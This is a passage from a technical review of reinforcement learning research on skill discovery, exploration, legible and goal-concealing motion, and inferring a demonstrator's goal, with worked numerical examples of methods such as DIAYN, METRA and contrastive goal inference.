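The trained discriminator can also be used to imitate a demonstrator. Given the states in a demonstration, it finds the skill label most likely to have produced them, and the agent runs that skill. On the half-cheetah this worked for standing upright, flipping and face-planting, but not for a handstand. In 600 further tests, DIAYN followed the demonstrator more closely than versions with less entropy, learned label probabilities or only five skills. The demonstrations in those tests came from another run of the same algorithm, so they showed the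 kinds of behaviour DIAYN tends to learn. The failed handstand is a better indication of how well it imitates other behaviour.

### The reward stops growing once skills can be told apart

Suppose an agent on a long line has two labels and learns to go one step left for the first and one step right for the second. A discriminator can identify the label every time from where the agent stops, so the agent scores the maximum of 0.69. Going twenty steps in each direction also scores 0.69, so the objective gives the agent no reason to explore the rest of the line.

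Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue in *METRA* that skill-learning methods based on mutual information often learn simple, static behaviours, because mutual information depends on whether two distributions overlap and not on how far apart they are. In their tests, DIAYN left large parts of the ant's surroundings unvisited.

Eysenbach and colleagues had seen the problem in 2018 and used the entropy term to address it, but their own experiment suggests that it is only a partial solution. In a two-dimensional box, skills with little entropy travelled far in different directions but missed large areas between them. More entropy filled in some of the gaps, but even more made the skills hard to tell apart. The term encourages a skill to spread out until it reaches areas covered by other skills, but it doesn't directly reward distance.

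### The discriminator penalises new states

The agent may avoid a new place even when going there would make its skills easier to distinguish. The discriminator has no data from that place and predicts poorly, so the agent's first visit brings little reward, or even a negative one. With 128 labels, the reward can reach ln 128, or 4.85, in a familiar state, but it is zero in an unfamiliar state where the discriminator assigns equal probability to every label. Gregor and colleagues had already noticed this problem in 2016 and gave it as one reason for developing the second version of their method.

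Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning More Skills through Optimistic Exploration*, point out that a discriminator can be unsure because two skills really do visit the same state, or because it has hardly seen the state before. The agent should avoid the first situation and seek out the second. To separate them, they train several discriminators and add a bonus for disagreement:

bonus = entropy of the average guess − average entropy of the guesses

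With two labels and two discriminators, the bonus is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If both discriminators have seen a state often and both predict 50–50, the two entropies are equal and the bonus is zero. If the state is new and one predicts 90–10 while the other predicts 10–90, the average prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.693, but each separate prediction has an entropy of only 0.325, so the bonus is 0.368. The bonus fades as data accumulates and the discriminators' predictions converge.

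Strouse and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms with 104 states, 103 of which the agent could reach in an episode. Without a bonus, the agent learned fewer than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With the disagreement bonus, it explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, with the best runs reaching around 90. A simple bonus for rarely visited states worked as well here, so this test is better evidence for the diagnosis than for the disagreement bonus. The results on 57 Atari games are stronger evidence for the disagreement bonus, because it again increased the number of skills, while random network distillation, a popular general-purpose exploration bonus, did not.

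Having more skills was also useful. When Strouse and colleagues gave the discriminators a target state in the four rooms and ran the skill the discriminators picked, agents with more skills reached more of the targets. But the bonus doesn't change what the agent ultimately maximises, so an agent with two labels has no lasting reason to go beyond one step left and one step right.

### No set of skills is best for every task

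Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that, however many labels are used, the skills are not guaranteed to include an optimal one for every task.

A policy can be described by the fraction of time it spends in each state, with later visits discounted. For a world with |S| states, this description is a point in |S|-dimensional space, and the achievable points form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of its point, so for any reward that depends on the state, some corner of the polytope is optimal.

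Mutual information equals the average divergence between each skill's point and the average point of all the skills. Maximising it pushes the skills out to corners of the polytope, so each is optimal for some reward. All the skills in use must also be equally far from the average. Each new skill adds another condition on the average, and barring coincidences, no more than |S| different skills can satisfy all these conditions, so extra labels only produce copies of existing skills. The polytope can have as many as |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions. For 10 states and 4 actions, that means at most 10 different skills and up to 1,048,576 corners.

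Maximising mutual information brings the skills' average state distribution as close as possible to the achievable state distribution farthest from it. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this average is the best starting point when an adversary chooses the reward, if the aim is to minimise the reward the agent misses after adapting plus the divergence between its old and new state distributions.

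This kind of adaptation is idealised because it moves directly from one distribution of states to another, while a real agent has to change its network's weights and find out by trial and error which states it then reaches. The theorem doesn't quite explain DIAYN's faster learning either, since those runs started from the best single skill for the task rather than the average of all of them. Jin and colleagues' guarantee for every reward depends on stored data and a planner, which a fixed set of skills can't replace.

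### Rewarding distance

Park and colleagues kept the labels but replaced the discriminator's reward. In METRA, a label is a direction z, and a network φ turns each state into a point in a small space. The reward for moving from s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, with ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for any two states one step apart

When the rewards are summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the distance between the first and last points in direction z. The constraint stops the network from inflating the reward by stretching the space, so the agent can get more reward only by reaching places that take many steps to get to. On the line, moving one step now gives a total reward of 1, and moving twenty steps gives 20. Formally, METRA replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence in mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn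 one distribution into another.

Measuring distance in steps matters when the agent sees only images, because the difference in pixels is a poor measure of how far apart two places are. Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments, four in which a robot moves around and one in which it handles objects in a kitchen. METRA had the best coverage in most of them. It was also the only method with which a four-legged robot and a humanoid learned to move in various directions from images, though the researchers coloured the floor so that the robots could tell where they were. METRA's distance is the same in both directions, which could be a handicap where going somewhere is much easier than coming back.

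Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, disputed that this was a break with mutual information. ("MISL" stands for mutual information skill learning.) They show that METRA trains its network φ on something close to a contrastive bound on mutual information. This bound uses a score f that should be high for a movement and its true label and low for the same movement and a random label:

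I ≥ E[f − ln E_z′ exp(f(z′))]

The second term is a normaliser, much like the partition function, and METRA's reward leaves it out. Zheng and colleagues analyse single movements, but the effect is easier to see over a whole walk along the line. Let f be the agent's displacement times its label, which is −1 or +1. After one step in the right direction, f is 1 and the normaliser is 0.43, so the full expression gives a reward of 0.57. After twenty steps, f is 20 and the normaliser is 19.31, so the reward is 0.69. The normaliser cancels nearly all of the gain from going farther, and without it the reward after twenty steps would be 20.

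Zheng and colleagues' method, contrastive successor features, learns φ directly from the contrastive bound and keeps the exploration-friendly reward. It has fewer components than METRA and performed about as well on six tasks. They conclude that mutual information can largely explain METRA's success. That is fair for the network φ, but their method also needs the extra term for exploration, so the original objection to the plain discriminator reward still holds.

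Much of the newer work builds on distance-based methods. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) adds knowledge of symmetries, and *COLLIE* (2026) guides the agent towards meaningful behaviour. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) still uses discriminators. It trains a four-legged robot with several, each of which receives a different part of the observations and produces its own reward. *UpSkill* (2026) applies mutual information to language models so that different labels lead to different answers to the same problem, and relates this to the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct.

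### Reward-free objectives compared in 2026

Learning skills is one way to train an agent without rewards, but it isn't clear that it's the best one for exploration. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) compared their own objective, ROVER, with several others. ROVER directly trains a single policy to spread its time evenly over the states it can reach. In one test, the agent steered a ball through a U-shaped maze. After 250,000 training steps, they ran each final policy 50 times and measured how much of the maze it visited.

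| Method | What it rewards | Maze covered, from images | From position and velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | nothing | 76% | 76% |
| CIC | distinguishable skills, plus exploration | 20% | 82% |
| SMM | matching a target spread of states | 25% | 60% |
| APT | states far from those already seen | 65% | 65% |
| MaxEnt | high entropy of visited states | 17% | 20% |
| RND | states a network predicts badly | 24% | 48% |
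| ROVER | even coverage by the final policy | 81% | 83% |

Random actions covered more of the maze than any of the five earlier methods when the agent saw images, and more than four of them when it saw position and velocity. Pratticò and colleagues attribute this to changing rewards during training. A place stops giving reward once the agent knows it, so the agent moves on and its policy no longer covers the earlier places. The agent may have visited the whole maze during training and still end with a policy that stays in one corner.

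This measure favours ROVER, which was designed for it, over methods meant to collect varied data. Park and colleagues had instead credited exploration methods with every place they visited during training, and those methods still did worse than METRA in most environments. Random movement can also cover three quarters of the maze, so the maze is a weak test of whether a method can get to places that are hard to reach. Pratticò and colleagues tested neither DIAYN nor METRA, so their results don't show how those two would compare with ROVER. CIC, the skill-based method they did include, almost matched ROVER when learning from position and velocity but did very badly from images, which fits Park and colleagues' point that distances are harder to learn from pixels.

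METRA and contrastive successor features first learn skills and then train a controller to use them. Wayfarer, the agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), instead learns skills while pursuing a task, so the task influences which parts of the game it sees and which skills it develops.

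## Acting so that an observer can or cannot tell the goal

A skill label has no meaning outside training, so an agent can attach any behaviour to it. An agent with a real goal has less freedom because it has to reach that goal. But there are usually several good ways to get there, and some reveal the goal sooner than others. The office worker could drift towards the left-hand wall well before the fork, or keep to the middle of the corridor until reaching it.

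### Legible robot motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. When a robot reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together, the straight path is predictable, but for much of the way it could lead to either bottle. A path that first bends away from the other bottle is less predictable but more legible.

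Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the full method. They assume an observer who expects efficient movement and infers the goal with Ziebart and colleagues' destination ratio. To simplify the ratio, they count only the best path to each goal, with cost V. After the hand has moved from S to Q, the observer's belief is then

p(g | S→Q) ∝ p(g) × exp(V(S, g) − V(Q, g))

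The legibility score is the observer's belief in the true goal g\*, averaged over the movement:

legibility = ∫ p(g\* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement, for example T − t for a movement of length T. The planner starts from the most efficient path and changes it in small steps that raise the score.

Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0), the target is at (1, 2) and the other object is at (−1, 2). If the cost of the best path between two points is half the squared distance, the odds in favour of the target are e²ˣ, where x is the hand's horizontal position. Halfway along the straight path, x is 0.5 and the observer gives the target a probability of 73%. If the hand swings out to x = 1.5 at the same height, the probability is 95%. Animators also exaggerate movements to make the goal clearer, but the planner does this without being explicitly programmed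 to exaggerate.

The example also shows a flaw in the score. The odds keep growing with x, so the planner can always raise its score by swinging out farther. At x = 5 the modelled observer would be more than 99.99% sure of the target, but a real person might well think the robot was broken, a possibility the model leaves out because it compares only the listed goals. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the path's cost and maximise legibility within that limit.

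### What people made of the movements

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. Some participants rated how well the movement matched what they had expected, and the straight path scored 0.8 points higher than the legible one on a seven-point scale. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the target, and earned more points for earlier correct answers. They averaged 6.75 points with the legible path and 5.73 with the straight one, while random guessing would have earned 2.5. Both effects were small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation in responses.

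For HERB, the straight path was no more predictable than the curved one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach and got five different answers. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. The method depends on knowing what the observer considers efficient, and people evidently disagreed about that for an unfamiliar robot.

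A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, varied the cost limit for the dot. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then stopped improving, although the planner's own score kept rising. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were more confident about the target when the limit was 40 than when it was 320. At 320, they were more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

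These participants only watched videos. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues) studied physical collaboration and found that legible motion led to more fluent teamwork. Robotics researchers still use the 2013 score, as in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025). The score requires planning a whole path in advance, which doesn't work when a person shares the controls and may do something unexpected. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) instead scores each action by how much more probable it is under the user's inferred goal than under the most easily confused alternative, so the movement shows the user what the robot has inferred.

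Dragan and Srinivasa's observer doesn't suspect that the robot is trying to communicate. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026) found that people do take this possibility into account. In a game, sixty participants placed keys on trays to help another player, who knew the goal but not which key opened which door. Their placements correlated at 0.954 with a model that balanced informativeness against walking distance, and at 0.316 with a model that used only distance. In one layout, a second group saw a key halfway between two doors and concluded that it opened door 2, since someone who wanted to indicate door 1 would have used a tray on the left.

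### Misleading the observer

The same posterior can also help a planner conceal a goal. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) includes a path that is as legible as possible for a decoy, heading for the decoy first and turning towards the real goal later. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) points out that an agent whose only objective is to hide information may do nothing, so the agent also needs a task.

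### Training without a model of the observer

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, combined a task reward with a goal-inference term that doesn't require a model of the observer. In their setting, Alice knows which goal earns a reward in the current episode, and Bob has to infer it by watching her. Alice knows whether Bob is a friend or an opponent, but she trains alone. She maximises

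E[r] + βI

where I measures how much her behaviour reveals about the goal. Here β plays the part of λ in the opening section, so a positive value rewards Alice for revealing the goal and a negative one for hiding it. It has nothing to do with the β of the Boltzmann-rational model.

Strouse and colleagues tried two versions of I. Action information, I(A; G | S), is how much Alice's action reveals about the goal to someone who knows her state. State information, I(S; G), is how much a state she visits reveals about the goal.

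By definition, action information is the average of ln [p(a | s, g) / p(a | s)]. The numerator is Alice's policy for the goal, π_g(a | s). For the denominator, Strouse and colleagues average her policies over the goals, each weighted by its prior probability ρ(g):

π₀(a | s) = Σ ρ(g) π_g(a | s)

They describe π₀ as Alice's habit, meaning what she would do without knowing the goal. Averaging the logarithm over actions gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so

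I(A; G | S) = E[KL(π_g(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s))]

In the corridor, the worker turns left 88% of the time if she wants coffee and 12% of the time if she wants the printer, so her habit is 50–50. The divergence is 0.328 nats for either goal, which equals the mutual information in the opening section.

The reward for each step becomes

r̃ = r + β KL(π_g(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s))

Alice can calculate the extra term from her own policy. After each episode, a standard policy-gradient update makes her more likely to take actions that lead to a high total of r̃. This total includes the effect of what she will reveal or hide later. The update also contains β times the gradient of the divergence, which changes how much she reveals in the current state.

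State information is the average of ln [p(s | g) / p(s)], which Alice estimates by counting her visits to each state under each goal. By Bayes' rule, this log ratio equals ln p(g | s) − ln p(g). DIAYN's reward is the same expression, but it uses a discriminator instead of counts. Strouse and colleagues avoided a discriminator because, in their setting, it would amount to a more specific model of the observer. Their update also makes the state less common under the other goals.

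### Alice and Bob's two games

In the first game, both players start in random squares on a five-by-five grid with goals in the top corners. The correct corner is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Strouse and colleagues trained Alice with β at 0.025, 0 and −0.025.

Suppose Alice starts in the middle of the bottom row, four moves up and two moves sideways from either goal. With a positive β she goes sideways first, which reveals the goal immediately. With a negative β she goes up first, which hides the goal until her fifth move. Both routes take six moves, and both identify the goal once complete, so the mutual information between goal and path is ln 2 either way. The training reward still differs between the routes because it includes a divergence at every step where her two policies differ, which is all six steps when she reveals the goal early and only two when she hides it.

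The researchers then fixed Alice's policy and trained Bob to watch her, using a recurrent network that let him remember her earlier moves. They trained five Alices for each β and ten Bobs for each Alice, and reported the best Bob in each group. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she revealed it, and Alice reached it first correspondingly more often. With β = 0, the results fell between the two, but closer to those for revealing. Action and state information had similar effects.

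In the second game, each player needs a key to open a door and can pick up only one key. Alice can take a key that fits the correct door, or hide her goal by walking farther for a master key that fits both. Bob starts closer to the doors, so he wins if he learns the goal early. With β at 0 or 0.25, Alice always took the shortest route, and Bob beat or tied her in nearly every episode. With β at −0.25, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bob then beat or tied her much less than half the time. The detour delayed Alice's reward in training but helped her once she had an opponent.

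Tsitsiklis and Xu had derived a similar trade-off between delay and secrecy under stricter assumptions. Strouse and colleagues did not establish when their method achieves the best possible trade-off. They also noticed that a 2017 method by Teh and colleagues for sharing knowledge between tasks uses almost the same reward with a negative β. That method keeps the policies for different goals close to a common one, which would also make the goals harder to tell apart.

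### Information in actions or in states

Strouse and colleagues reward the helpful Alice for information about her goal in her actions, whereas DIAYN penalises such information. The difference matters when an observer can't see the actions. Suppose the robot in Eysenbach and colleagues' example grips the cup hard for one goal and gently for the other, without moving it. The action information is then ln 2 and the state information is zero. A positive weight on action information would encourage this signal, although a person across the room would learn nothing from it.

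On Strouse and colleagues' grid, almost every action moves Alice to a different square, so the two measures lead to similar behaviour. DIAYN's penalty can't remove all the information about the skill from the actions, because two skills that start in the same state must produce different actions at some point before their states can differ. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out more generally that a goal can affect the world only if the agent acts differently for different goals.

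### Does information limit what Bob can infer?

Strouse and colleagues describe action and state information as upper bounds on Bob's performance. They argue that if either is zero, Bob can't do better than chance from that source alone. For state information, this holds only if Bob sees a single state. For example, Alice might start at a random point on a circular corridor and walk clockwise for one goal and anticlockwise for the other. She visits every part of the corridor equally often under both goals, so the state information is zero, but Bob can tell the goal from two successive positions.

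Action information does better at limiting what Bob learns, provided it is added up over the whole episode. Suppose Alice steps left 60% of the time under one goal and 40% under the other. Each step carries only 0.020 nats of information about her goal, and a Bob who sees a single step guesses correctly 60% of the time. After 100 steps he is right about 98% of the time. The average per step therefore doesn't limit what he can learn from an episode, but the sum over all steps does, as long as Alice's starting state is unrelated to her goal. This is because her policy depends only on the goal and her current state, so on average Bob learns no more from her next move if he remembers her earlier ones than if he doesn't. Alice's training reward also adds up the steps, although it discounts later ones.

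*Goal Revelation* (the 2026 paper) measures the mutual information between the goal and the whole trajectory, relative to the observer's prior. This measure depends on the order of Alice's states in the circular corridor, but not on how early she reveals the goal, which was the only difference between her paths in the first game.

Strouse and colleagues also argue that, with two goals, more information means fewer wrong guesses. This is true of a single belief, but it can fail when information and accuracy are averaged over episodes. If Alice reveals the goal completely in half of the episodes and not at all in the rest, Bob gets 0.347 nats on average and guesses correctly 75% of the time. If she always leaves him 80% sure of one goal, he gets 0.193 nats on average but guesses correctly 80% of the time.

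A Bob with limited computing power may be unable to decode the information about Alice's goal in her actions. For example, Alice could signal one goal by making her first two moves the same and the other by making them different. The two moves together would identify the goal perfectly, but a Bob who can only add up evidence from each move separately would do no better than chance. A high total of action information therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular friend will understand Alice, though a low total does guarantee concealment from any observer who sees only her states and actions.

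The experiments were unlikely to expose this weakness, because each Bob trained for 200,000 steps with the Alice he was watching and could learn her particular signals. A person meeting a robot for the first time hasn't had that practice. Dragan and Srinivasa's method starts from movements that people are likely to understand, but it needs a reasonable model of those people, and the model used for HERB was wrong.

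### Rewards for predicting another agent's beliefs

Later researchers have rewarded agents for their effect on each other's understanding. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), each agent's network includes explicit beliefs about the environment. An agent receives its task reward plus λ times a second reward, which is higher the better it predicts the other agents' beliefs. It can increase this second reward by getting better at prediction or by acting in ways that make those beliefs easier to predict. The second reward doesn't depend on whether the beliefs are true, so an agent can earn as much by reliably fooling an opponent as by reliably informing a partner.

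The test was a game with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Two "good" agents share a reward for staying near the target and keeping an adversary away from it. The adversary isn't told which landmark is the target and has to learn it from the good agents' movements.

| Training | Good agents' reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit beliefs | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| Explicit beliefs, no prediction reward | 2.21 | −15.17 |
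| Prediction reward for the good agents | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| Prediction reward for the adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Whichever side received the prediction reward did better. The good agents sometimes swapped landmarks, which may have confused the adversary. Oguntola and colleagues call the results preliminary, since they come from five training runs per condition in one simple game. The method also requires access to the other agents' beliefs, but only during training.

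### Wanting to be understood

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, asked which rewards would lead two agents to seek each other out when they have no task. They adapted a psychology experiment used with people. Two agents move around a circle, and each senses the same signal whether it crosses the other agent, a stationary object or the other agent's "shadow", which moves at a fixed distance from that other agent. Only a meeting between the agents produces a signal for both.

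The first reward was for curiosity. Each agent had a network that predicted whether the agent would sense a crossing at the next step, and the reward was highest when a confident prediction turned out to be wrong. The agents had no lasting preference for each other. Fernando and colleagues explain that every predictor has weaknesses, so an agent can keep finding ways to be surprised by a stationary object.

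Rewards for reciprocal behaviour did bring the agents together. One version rewarded an agent for copying a pattern of crossings it had sensed, or for producing a pattern that it then sensed back. Another used the mutual information between an agent's recent crossings and those it sensed before or afterwards, which rewarded the agent both for influencing its partner and for being influenced. The agents still sought each other out when a two-step delay between sensing and acting forced them to anticipate each other. An object can't respond in these ways, so the agents got no reward from it.

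None of these rewards uses a goal posterior, and at this stage the agents had no goals to infer. An agent is understood, in this sense, when the response it gets depends on what it has just done. A further experiment gave the first agent a private goal. It received a signal indicating which half of the circle its partner should be in, and a reward when the partner was there. The partner received no reward for being there. With the mutual-information reward, the first agent learned to guide its partner by interacting with it, which the partner found rewarding. Without the mutual-information reward, the partner didn't cooperate.

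Removing the reward for being influenced did not change how often the agents met in the original game, because they took turns influencing each other. But it reduced performance in the guiding task, where only one agent had something to communicate. Each pair trained together, so Fernando and colleagues don't expect an agent's habits to work with a different partner. They suggest training agents with changing partners and then testing them with people.

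## Practising without rewards, then inferring a demonstrator's goal

To infer a goal, an observer needs a model of how an agent with that goal would behave. Ziebart and colleagues calculated one from a road map, and Bob learned his by watching Alice for 200,000 steps. An agent that has practised many tasks can also use its own experience. If it has often tried to reach the kitchen, it can compare those attempts with what somebody else does.

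*Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues, 2020) applied goal inference to an agent's own past attempts so that it could learn more from each one. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025) used an agent's practice to infer the goal of a demonstrator it had never seen.

### Relabelling old attempts

Suppose a robot arm tries to reach the left corner of a table and ends up in the middle. The attempt failed, but it is a good example of how to reach the middle. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, stores the attempt a second time with the middle as its goal. This relabelling gives the agent successes to learn from when it rarely reaches the goals it is given.

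The rule is harder to apply when a task isn't a place to reach. A two-legged walker's tasks might each weigh speed, posture and effort differently. Every trajectory earns some reward under every weighting, so no single task is the one the trajectory "reached". Assigning each trajectory to the task that gives it the highest reward doesn't work either, because most trajectories would then be assigned to the easiest task.

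Eysenbach and colleagues derived a general rule by asking what the agent's data would ideally look like. An ideal agent would receive tasks g according to the prior p(g) and produce trajectories according to the maximum-entropy model. Together these define a target distribution p(τ, g). The aim is to bring the agent's actual data, q(τ, g), as close to it as possible, which means minimising

KL(q(τ, g) ‖ p(τ, g))

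One way to do this is to keep the tasks fixed and improve the trajectories. This is ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning on many tasks at once, and Z can be ignored because the policy doesn't affect it. The other way is to keep the trajectories fixed and change their labels. For each trajectory, the best labels maximise

Σ_g q(g | τ) [R_g(τ) + ln p(g) − ln Z_g − ln q(g | τ)]

This is an expected value plus an entropy, like the expression that the policy maximises in the soft value recursion, so the solution has the same exponential form:

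q(g | τ) ∝ p(g) exp(R_g(τ) − ln Z_g)

The best labels therefore follow the maximum-entropy goal posterior. Reinforcement learning lowers the divergence by changing the behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning lowers the same divergence by changing the labels.

In the earlier two-goal example, the agent should relabel τ₁ as goal 2 with probability 0.63 and as goal 1 with probability 0.37. It should relabel τ₂, which is good only for goal 1, as goal 2 with probability 0.19. Adding 3 to every reward under goal 2 doesn't change how an agent should behave, but without Z, the agent would then relabel τ₂ as goal 2 with probability 0.73. With Z, the probability stays at 0.19 because Z₂ rises by the same factor and cancels the effect of the added reward.

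Hindsight experience replay is the special case where the reward is 0 for ending at the goal and minus infinity for ending anywhere else. Only the state where the trajectory ended then has any posterior probability of being the goal.

### How much relabelling helps

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best labels never move the data further from the target, and that the improvement is at least the average divergence between the old labels and the new ones. Suppose an untrained agent in the two-goal example picks each trajectory a third of the time, whatever its goal. Its data diverge from the target by 0.400 nats, and relabelling lowers this to 0.294. The rest remains because the agent produces the worthless τ₃ too often, and relabelling doesn't change how often each trajectory occurs. If the agent already behaved ideally, relabelling would have no effect.

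The target distribution comes from the 2008 model, so it has the same problem with chance events. Eysenbach and colleagues equate ln Z with the highest sum of reward and entropy that any policy can achieve. The two are equal in a deterministic world, but in the earlier gamble ln Z is 2.92 and the highest achievable sum is 1.47.

In practice, most algorithms store single steps instead of whole trajectories, so Eysenbach and colleagues replaced the total reward with the soft Q-value, which estimates what the agent can still earn. Their procedure is:

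1. Draw a batch of stored steps, each with the task the agent was pursuing.
2. Compute the soft Q-value of every step under every task in the batch.
3. Estimate Z for each task by averaging exp(Q) over the steps.
4. Draw a new task for each step, with probability proportional to exp(Q)/Z.

A step can now be labelled with a goal that its own trajectory never reached. In a small grid world, one stored trajectory led from A to B and crossed another that led from C to D. For a step near A, the posterior assigned high probability to both B and D as goals, because the agent could have turned towards D at the crossing. An agent trained on these labels reached every goal in the grid, while one trained with final-state relabelling reached only the goals in the top row.

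In each of six simulated goal-reaching tasks, the method learned at least as fast as relabelling with the final state, a later state or a random task, or not relabelling. When the researchers made success much rarer in two of the tasks, it was the only method that learned anything. It also sped up learning on three sets of tasks that older relabelling methods couldn't handle, including the walker's.

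Two of Eysenbach and colleagues' observations suggest that the posterior isn't the whole explanation. Random relabelling was a strong competitor once they had tuned the number of learning updates per step. And relabelling every sample was often worse than relabelling none, so they relabelled half. They speculate that the original tasks supply useful examples of failure. The proof doesn't rule out either result, since it concerns how close the data are to ideal data, not how quickly an algorithm learns from them.

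The clearest test of the inference itself used demonstrations with their task labels removed. One set contained 900 demonstrations of nine tasks at a desk, such as pushing a button or moving a block. Copying them all without regard to task was no better than acting at random, but inferring the tasks before copying earned much more reward. On a running task, the researchers added a constant to one task's reward, as in the example above. This sharply reduced performance when the inference left out Z, but had no effect when it included Z.

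All of this requires a reward function for every task, and the only thing left to infer is which one a trajectory fits. Wantlin and colleagues did not use reward functions.

### Practising on rarely visited states

In zero-shot imitation, an agent first practises alone, without rewards or demonstrations. It then sees one demonstration and has to do the same task without further training. Contrastive inverse reinforcement learning, a method for this problem, assumes that the demonstrator is trying to reach some state, infers which one, and gives that state to the practised policy as its goal.

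They motivate this with the example of a wedding guest who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding. The guest spends more time on the aeroplane but travels for the wedding. A method that assumes the most visited states are the most valued will often get such cases wrong.

During practice, the agent learns which actions lead to which states by a method from *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. A critic f(s, a, g) learns to tell states that really came later in the same trajectory from states drawn at random from memory. The ideal critic is

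f(s, a, g) = ln [p(g in the future | s, a) / p(g in memory)]

If the kitchen makes up 2% of the future states after a left turn but 0.5% of the states in memory, f is ln 4, or 1.39. For a fixed goal, exp(f) is proportional to the discounted chance of being at that goal later, so the policy can use it as a measure of value. Wantlin and colleagues added the entropy bonus from Levine's article and another network to estimate future entropy.

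The agent chooses its own practice goals by fitting a kernel density estimate, a kind of smoothed histogram, to the states in its memory and picking the stored state with the lowest density. Wantlin and colleagues call this GoalKDE. An agent on a long line would tend to pick the farthest points it had reached, try to return to them, and sometimes end up farther out. It therefore keeps a reason to explore, which an agent with two skill labels loses once the labels are easy to tell apart.

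GoalKDE therefore drives the exploration, with a little help from the entropy bonus. The critic and policy learn to reach the chosen states, and a separate goal model q(g | τ) learns to infer goals by maximising

E[ln q(g | τ)]

This is the same expression as the goal-inference term in the opening section, but here it changes only the goal model. The agent gets no reward for behaviour that reveals its goal, whereas DIAYN's agent gets almost all of its reward that way. Removing the goal model would not change how the agent practises, but the agent could no longer interpret a demonstration.

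Yoo and Seo (2022), in *Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did add such a term to an imitator's reward. Their agent gets more reward when a posterior can identify the sub-task it is working on, such as grasping a block. It did about as well as its closest predecessor on three simpler tasks, and they report larger gains on harder ones. Their claim that the term is a special case of the relabelling objective is doubtful, because that objective penalises labels for departing from the prior, while their term rewards a confident posterior, which will usually be far from the prior.

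### Why the goal model accounts for difficulty

The goal model never calculates Z, but it can still learn the correct posterior. Suppose the agent in the two-goal example practises each goal 1,000 times. It produces τ₁ about 468 times under goal 1 and 787 times under goal 2. A model trained to guess the goal from τ₁ will learn to give goal 2 a probability of 787/1,255, or 0.63. The practice data already reflect Z, because an agent with several good options under goal 1 uses each of them less often.

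The training objective is highest when q equals the true posterior, as with the discriminators that infer skill labels. The trajectories come from a real policy, so the true transition probabilities cancel as they did in the opening section. The trained model therefore avoids the 2008 model's error with chance events, although the paper's formulas use that model.

Wantlin and colleagues call their method consistent, meaning that the goal model finds the correct posterior under ideal conditions. The posterior may still be spread over several goals if one demonstration can't separate them. The ideal conditions are also demanding:

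- The practised policy has to be optimal for every goal. If the agent is bad at reaching the kitchen, it will have a wrong idea of how people get there.
- The demonstrator has to be a maximum-entropy agent with the same degree of randomness.
- The demonstrator's task has to be a state in the model's goal space.
- The demonstrator's goals have to be as common as the agent's practice goals.

The last condition is explicit in the proof, but GoalKDE makes it hard to meet because it is designed to pick unusual states. If the agent in the example practised goal 1 three times as often as goal 2, the model would learn a probability of 0.36 for goal 2 after τ₁ instead of 0.63. An observer who knew both priors could correct for this by reweighting, but Wantlin and colleagues don't describe doing this.

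The published pseudocode also seems to train the goal model on goals drawn from later states in the same trajectory, instead of on the practice goals. This is right for the critic, but a goal model trained this way would learn where an agent is likely to be later. A guest boarding the aeroplane, for example, is more likely to be in a seat later than at a wedding. The difference is small if the agent reaches its goals quickly and stays there, but the consistency proof assumes that the model learns from the goals the agent was pursuing.

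### Does a step-by-step goal model lose anything?

A network that takes in a whole demonstration is large and hard to train. Wantlin and colleagues instead multiply together one distribution for each step:

q(g | τ) = ∏ₜ q(g | sₜ, aₜ)

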